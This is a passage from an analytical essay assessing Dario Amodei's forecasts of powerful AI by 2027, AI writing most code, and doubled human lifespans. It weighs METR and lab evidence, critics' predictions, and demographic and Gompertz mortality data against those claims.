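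speed-up of labour = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the current figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimate it at about 12.

A tenfold speed-up is double Greenblatt's September milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's findings that AI is progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Greenblatt's conversion gives the same figure, since he had equated engineers working ten times as fast with AI progress about 70 per cent faster. At the low end of METR's range, though, AI's contribution would multiply the pace of progress by only about 1.24 (1 + 0.8 × 0.3), which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for the year.

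There is no public sign that Anthropic has reached the December milestone of AI doing virtually all of its research engineering. When Lifland and colleagues extrapolated a chart of how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks, the trend didn't reach an AI that could replace the company's researchers until late 2027. Anthropic may therefore be ahead of Greenblatt's timetable on speed but behind it on full automation.

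In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31 per cent chance that DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for automated AI research before the end of 2027. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. DeepMind's experience is a reason to doubt that progress is accelerating across the industry, but Amodei's forecast would be met if a single company succeeded.

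### Mathematics, puzzles and code

AI has already met one part of Amodei's definition, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. In November 2026 it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in papers dated 4 December. The main result has a computer-checked proof, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

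In the August interview, Patel objected that AI had settled specific conjectures without inventing anything like group theory. Greenblatt replied that founding group theory was among the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics. Amodei's standard is a Nobel Prize winner, and few laureates have founded a field that important.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the same standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, so some of the remaining difficulty lay in the software around the model.

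Results on everyday programming are less impressive. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI's changes to software on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model. Similarly, Greenblatt had found in the spring that AI finished months of work but the code was poor.

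### What still lags

AI still works poorly without supervision when its results are hard to test. In Greenblatt's software projects, it tended to stop too early, and he had to remind it of its priorities. On a hard AI research task, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress because it kept adjusting details when it needed better ideas. By August he thought AI could match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but said that being mediocre at such research "is not that helpful".

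AI's reliability lags far behind its peak performance. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on easily tested software tasks that take people years or even decades, but 90 per cent of the time only on those that take hours or days. He attributes most of this gap to differences between tasks, which suggests that AI will often fail again when it retries a task it has failed. Much office work also lacks the easily run tests that let AI catch its own mistakes in software.

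Video editing is an example. Patel asks guests when AI will be able to replace his video editors, and in August 2026 he still employed human editors. Greenblatt guessed that AI would be able to do the job around the time it fully automates AI research, depending on how much effort companies put into video.

Forecasts that include physical work are later. Greenblatt's median date for AI to be worth more than people across manufacturing, mining, construction, research and war was late 2034. He cites Cotra's median of mid-2032 for a similar milestone. Amodei gave no date for robotics, so neither forecast counts against him.

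### The forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code

In March 2025 Amodei made a prediction with a much earlier deadline, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in "three to six months", or by September 2025 at the latest, and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

The first part of the prediction failed. Greenblatt reached that judgment in November 2025, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. At Anthropic, AI probably wrote a majority of the code that engineers added to the company's projects, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. Amodei hadn't limited his prediction to Anthropic, and if a company that builds these tools and uses them heavily fell short, the rest of the software industry almost certainly did too.

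Amodei was right about the direction. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, and DeepMind's October report supports this. But "most" is weaker than "essentially all", and the claim covers only a handful of unusual firms.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how close powerful AI is. In autumn 2025, when AI was already writing much of their code, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them only 20 to 40 per cent faster. An engineer may use the time saved on typing to check what the AI wrote.

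### Whether the dates have moved

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, meaning between January 2027 and January 2028, or considerably further. In June he wrote that it was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", meaning until between June 2027 and June 2028.

The end of Amodei's forecast window is therefore about six months later than it was at Davos. The start is nearly a year and a half later, though much of that shift was unavoidable once 2026 began without powerful AI. Both restatements are conditional or hedged, so neither formally withdraws the original guess. But powerful AI arriving in spring 2028 would fit what he wrote in June 2026 and refute what he said in January 2025. We should judge the Davos forecast by its own deadline, the end of 2027.

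By autumn, Amodei was more worried that AI would advance too fast than that it would be delayed. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He called on the industry to slow down, and thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". He proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, the same process he had used to justify the 2027 date.

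At Davos, Amodei made no exception for companies choosing to slow down, so his forecast will be wrong if powerful AI doesn't exist by the end of 2027, even if the delay was deliberate. But if governments or companies had held development back by a year, the miss would be little evidence of whether his technical argument was sound.

The delays so far are too short to explain a missed forecast. Anthropic postponed the basic training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei could fairly blame a slowdown only if it held back every leading developer and lasted longer than the time by which his forecast was late.

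### How the critics' predictions have done

LeCun said in January 2025 that human-level AI would not arrive within two years. With seven weeks of that period left, he will almost certainly be right. He also said that LLMs in their purest form can't invent new things. The systems that now settle famous conjectures add search and further training, so he could argue that they aren't pure LLMs, but his claim was badly wrong as a guide to what LLM-based systems would achieve. His prediction that nobody sensible will build AI around LLMs by 2030 remains open.

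Marcus was right that the 90 per cent forecast would miss its date. But he called Amodei's coding predictions "fantasy", which looks too strong now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. So far the evidence is also against his warning that models were reaching a ceiling, at least on tasks that a computer can check. His bet with Brundage runs until the end of 2027. The recent mathematical results make it easier to argue that AI has made a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage could then win without a great book or screenplay, but only if the judges accept mathematics and find that people gave little help.

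Hassabis expected AI to master coding and mathematics before natural science, and so far it has progressed in that order. He also gave even odds of fully human-level AI by the end of the decade, and it is too early to judge that forecast.

In 2026, AI became much better at long, easily tested tasks than Greenblatt had predicted, and METR's central estimate of the speed-up is higher than he expected. He had said in advance that if the June milestones were met, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from about 6 per cent to perhaps 15, so even then he would have thought Anthropic's date unlikely.

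### What other forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts the most. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put events at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group's forecasters, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. On 10 November, after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues all expected such AI in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which is close to Amodei's forecast.

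Their simple extrapolations point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The methods rely heavily on data from Anthropic, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Amodei's date depends on both, because an AI that is excellent at AI research would still have to become excellent at biology and office work within months.

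For these reasons, Greenblatt's original estimate of a 6 per cent chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 now looks too low, but the public evidence doesn't justify an estimate above 50 per cent.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In a debate that Patel published in late November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. The respondents answered in April and May 2026, before the summer's acceleration, and "every occupation" is a stricter standard than "almost all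 things", but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of twenty years.

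## The argument for doubled lifespans, the objections and the evidence so far

Amodei's forecast of doubled lifespans requires both that a century of ordinary biology research would be enough to double them and that powerful AI could do that research in five to ten years. If a century of research would not extend lifespans to 150, AI could speed up biology tenfold and most people might still die before 100.

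### When the clock starts

In Gizmodo's headline, lifespans would double "within a decade", which means by January 2035. Amodei counts from the arrival of powerful AI, so his deadline is 2037 if it arrives in 2027 and 2040 if it arrives in 2030.

The remark about living to 150 by 2037 follows the same reasoning. According to the viewer's notes on Amodei's conversation with The Economist's editor, *I would bet even odds that by 2037*, he supposed that ordinary research could raise life expectancy from 70 or 80 to about 140 over a century, then divided the century by ten. The "even odds" appear only in the title of the notes, so it is safer to attribute to him the weaker "possible", which matches what he said on the panel.

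Amodei's figures of 140 and 150 only make sense as a doubling of life expectancy, not of maximum lifespan. Life expectancy is the average age at which newborns would die if a given year's death rates held throughout their lives, and in rich countries it is about 80. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age that any member of a species is known to have reached. For humans it is 122, so doubling it would mean someone living to 244.

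### Whether a century of biology would double lifespans

Amodei's main evidence is the rise in life expectancy during the 20th century. He wrote in his 2024 essay, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*, that it rose from about 40 to about 75, so doubling it again to 150 would be "on trend". He added that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by up to 50 per cent, and that some turtles live 200 years.

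The historical trend supports a doubling less than it appears to. Life expectancy rose by 35 years in the 20th century, but doubling it from 75 to 150 would require a gain of 75 years. In developed countries it rose by about three years a decade for most of that century, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. At that pace, a country with a life expectancy of 80 would reach 110 in another hundred years.

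Much of the earlier gain also came from saving children, which can't be repeated. Suppose a quarter of a population die as babies and everyone else dies at 70. Life expectancy is then about 52. If medicine saves all the babies, life expectancy rises to 70, although the oldest people still die at 70. Amodei acknowledged that slowing ageing would need different treatments from those that prevented early deaths, but argued that the size of the change had a precedent.

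In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) measured how far the old source of gains in life expectancy has run out. They grouped people in 23 rich countries by year of birth. For people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by an average of 0.46 years with each birth year. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, a slowdown of 37 to 52 per cent. On these forecasts, no generation born by 2000 will live to 100 on average.

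In Switzerland, the country studied in detail, 54 per cent of the slowdown came from children under five and only 5 per cent from people over 60. Child deaths are already so rare that reducing them further would add little to life expectancy. This undermines the extrapolation from the 20th century, but it doesn't prove that old age has a fixed limit.

### Olshansky's study

Gizmodo contrasted Amodei's forecast with a complaint about exaggerated promises from S. Jay Olshansky. Olshansky has argued for a limit to life expectancy since 1990, when he predicted that it was highly unlikely to pass 85. In October 2024 he and his colleagues published a test of the idea, *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the 21st Century*. They analyzed death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland,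 Sweden and Spain), plus Hong Kong and the United States.

Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to UIC Today's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Gains slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. At 2019 death rates, about 5 per cent of girls and 2 per cent of boys in these places would reach 100. Even in Hong Kong, which had the highest figures, only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys would do so.

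The team also calculated that if life expectancy in Japan had kept rising at the 20th-century pace, about one woman in five there would live past 120, and 6 per cent would reach 150. Olshansky told Scientific American he had hoped readers would find this ridiculous. Amodei's forecast goes much further, with 150 as the average lifespan.

Other researchers mostly accepted the data but disputed the word "implausible". In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for treatments against ageing, said the study gave no grounds for thinking a breakthrough implausible. William Mair, a Harvard biologist, made the same point more gently in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). Nobody was using treatments designed to slow ageing between 1990 and 2019, so the data don't show whether such treatments would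 work. Olshansky largely agrees. He called the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on the biology of ageing.

Newer data suggest that ordinary medicine is still adding years to life. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Across all regions, men's average yearly gain in life expectancy fell from 101 days in the 1990s to 65 in the 2010s. In the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy, it fell only from 90 days to 77. The paper describes progress in these leading regions as remarkably stable, but this overstates the stability for women, whose yearly gain there fell from 60 days to 44.

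These results are evidence against a limit just above today's figures, but they offer little support for Amodei's prediction. At a gain of 77 days a year, adding 80 years would take nearly four centuries.

### How far death rates would have to fall

A simple formula shows why the gains get harder. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. The death rate at age x is roughly

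a·e^(bx)

where a sets the overall level of risk and b sets how fast it rises with age. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives b as about 0.085 for American men in the 2010s. With b = 0.09, a round figure close to that, the risk of dying doubles about every eight years.

Now suppose medicine cuts the death rate k-fold at every age. The new rate is

(a/k)·e^(bx) = a·e^(b(x − ln(k)/b))

so everyone has the risk that used to belong to someone ln(k)/b years younger, and lives about that much longer. Halving every death rate adds ln(2)/0.09, or about 8 years. Preventing nine deaths in ten adds about 26. Adding 80 years takes a cut of e^(0.09 × 80), which is about 1,300-fold.

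An American man of 80 has roughly a 5 per cent chance of dying within a year. A 1,300-fold cut would reduce that to about 1 in 25,000. This is lower than the yearly risk for a Swiss eight-year-old, at the safest age of all, which is about 1 in 15,000 when calculated from Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues (2026), *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan*.

The formula is only a rough guide. It implies that adding one year of life expectancy requires cutting death rates by about 9 per cent. Olshansky's team calculated 9.5 per cent for men going from 82 to 83, but 20.3 per cent for women going from 88 to 89. Death rates have also fallen unevenly across ages. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, found that death rates tend to rise more steeply with age in populations where they are lower in early adulthood, so that the rates in industrialized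 countries converge at around age 95 to 100. That age has barely changed in three decades, although death rates among younger people have fallen substantially.

### What slowing ageing would change

The calculation assumes that b stays the same. Curing one disease lowers the death rate but doesn't necessarily change how fast it climbs. A treatment that slowed ageing itself should lower b, which would have a far larger effect. On the curve for American men, the most common age at death is about 86. Halving b throughout life would raise that age to about 155, close to what Amodei predicts, without requiring a separate cure for each disease.

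No human population has yet shown such a change. *Deciphering death* describes a comparison of India in 1900, Mexico in 1940, Sweden in 1949 and the United States at three dates. Overall death rates differed enormously, but in all of them the risk of dying doubled about every eight years after age 40.

The effect would also depend on when treatment started. If a man started at 50, his risk of dying would rise half as fast from then on, but he would keep the risk he had already built up. His most likely age at death would be about 105. Doubling the lifespan of people already in middle age would take a stronger treatment, such as one that repaired existing damage or almost completely stopped the rise in risk.

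A lower b might not even mean slower ageing. *Slowed Gompertzian ageing in long-lived C. elegans results from expansion of decrepitude* reports that in long-lived laboratory worms, the slower rise in death rates came from a longer period of frailty, which would be a poor outcome in people. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* uses b as the rate of ageing but warns that it tends to vary with a, which makes real differences in ageing hard to identify.

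Efimov and colleagues tried to estimate how long people would live if medicine cured every part of ageing except the random mutations that build up in the body's cells. They began with an imaginary population whose risk of death always stays the same as a Swiss 30-year-old's. Half of these people would still be alive after 1,759 years. The team then added mutations that kill cells, and assumed an organ fails once it has lost too many. In their model, the liver lasts for thousands of years because it can replace its cells, but neurons and heart muscle cells hardly divide. When the team included all the organs they modelled, the median lifespan fell to between 146 and 194 years.

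If the model is roughly right, biology allows a doubling. But in the model, a doubling requires curing every cause of ageing but one, which is a lot to expect even from a century of research. Amodei's examples show that turtles can live long lives and that rats' lives can be extended, but they don't show how hard it would be to double human lifespans.

### How much intelligence would speed up biology

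The other half of the argument depends on what Amodei, borrowing from economics, calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster added intelligence solves a problem when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from another genius.

Amodei accepts that biology is full of such waits. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human studies can take decades. Data are noisy, and the body is so complicated that the effect of any one part is hard to isolate. Many biologists therefore expect AI to improve the analysis of data but not the data themselves. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs people and robots to run them, and invents new methods, while these biologists are imagining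 a tool.

Amodei thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or altering living things. He thinks researchers' cleverness limits how many of these discoveries are made, because the same few people often make more than one, many of the projects were cheap, and some of the discoveries could have come much earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

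This is a reasonable argument, but its examples could be explained in other ways. Researchers who have made one big discovery get better funding and students, which helps them make another. CRISPR looks obvious in hindsight, but microbiologists knew of many other oddities in bacteria, and someone had to find out by experiment which were useful. Amodei also mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, whose work institutions failed to support for years. A cleverer inventor might have had the same trouble.

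Amodei is "very skeptical" of a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum time. His answer is to run many projects at once, which works for separate diseases but much less well for ageing. A laboratory mouse lives two or three years, so ten years allow only three or four full lifespan experiments in a row, and the result would still have to be tested in people.

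### Clinical trials

On the Davos panel, Amodei suggested that much of the work of clinical trials could move to earlier, faster stages. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he said early trials might answer questions that now need late-stage trials, experiments on cells might replace early trials, and simulations might replace a growing share of the cell experiments.

In his essay he also argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge trial to distinguish so small a gain from chance. The statistics support him, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works ten times as well needs about a hundredth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. He assumes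 a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

Vaccine trials are a poor guide to trials of ageing drugs, though. COVID-19 was spreading fast, so the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups soon diverged. If a drug halved b, the rate at which the risk of death rises with age, in healthy 50-year-olds, their death rate would be only 4 per cent lower than the untreated group's after one year and 35 per cent lower after ten. Only about 4 in 1,000 people die each year at that age, so even an enormous trial would show almost no difference in deaths at first. A treatment that reversed damage in 80-year-olds and immediately halved their death rate would have a visible effect within a year or two.

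Amodei acknowledged that ageing needs a "faster iteration loop". He hopes for reliable biomarkers, which are measurements of how fast someone is ageing, such as a blood test. But researchers would first have to show that a change in the biomarker predicts a longer life, and in humans that takes decades. This seems to be the weakest point in the five-to-ten-year estimate.

### What anyone could observe by 2037

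Nobody will be 150 in 2037, because everyone born in 1887 is dead. A 100-year-old in 2037 would not turn 150 until 2087. In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that the first person to reach 150 had already been born. The bet could run until 2150, when the youngest candidates would reach that age. Both men agreed that living to 150 would take a breakthrough against ageing.

Death rates could give an earlier answer. Statisticians calculate life expectancy from a single year's death rates, so it could in principle double by 2037 if the risk of dying stopped rising with age. They would still have to guess the death rates at 130 or 140, since nobody would be that old. More realistically, they could check whether 70- and 80-year-olds who took a treatment were dying at the rate of much younger people, and whether the gap was growing.

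Amodei also hopes that people could reach "escape velocity", where treatments improve fast enough to cancel out the effect of getting older. De Grey (2004) had discussed the idea in *Escape Velocity*. If b is 0.09, meaning that death rates rise by about 9 per cent with each year of age, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 9 per cent a year. That would add a year of life expectancy every year. Men in the leading regions of Western Europe gained 77 days a year in the 2010s, about a fifth of that speed.

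### The evidence so far

National figures show no sign of slower ageing. Life expectancy in the United States reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but a fall in drug overdose deaths explains much of the rise.

AI has helped with the early stages of drug development. Albert Bourla, the head of Pfizer, told the Davos panel that finding a target for a cancer drug used to take years and now takes months. One of the most advanced examples by mid-2025 was rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed with AI to treat a scarring disease of the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in Nature Medicine that June, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. Only 18 people took that dose, so the result is promising but not conclusive.

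The timing fits Amodei's account of what slows biology down. Insilico took about 18 months to go from a biological target to a candidate drug. More than three years after human testing began, the drug had reached only this small mid-stage trial.

Trials of treatments for ageing itself are even slower. The best-known proposal, TAME, would test the diabetes drug metformin in about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years, to see whether it delays several diseases of old age. Even a clear success would not show whether anyone can live to 150. Two such trials in sequence would take 12 years, which is longer than Amodei's timeframe.

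Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said at a product demonstration that Claude could draft a trial protocol and save "weeks of time", R&D World reported. He advised against letting it write trials or deal with regulators without human supervision. Saving weeks on a process that takes years is useful but far short of a tenfold speed-up.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". This prediction differs from the one he made at Davos because it doesn't mention lifespans and its 5–10 years begin in September 2026, whether or not powerful AI has arrived, and end between 2031 and 2036. Even if he is right about disease, lifespans might not double. Olshansky's team calculated that a life expectancy of just 110 would require medicine to cure or eliminate most of today's major causes of death.
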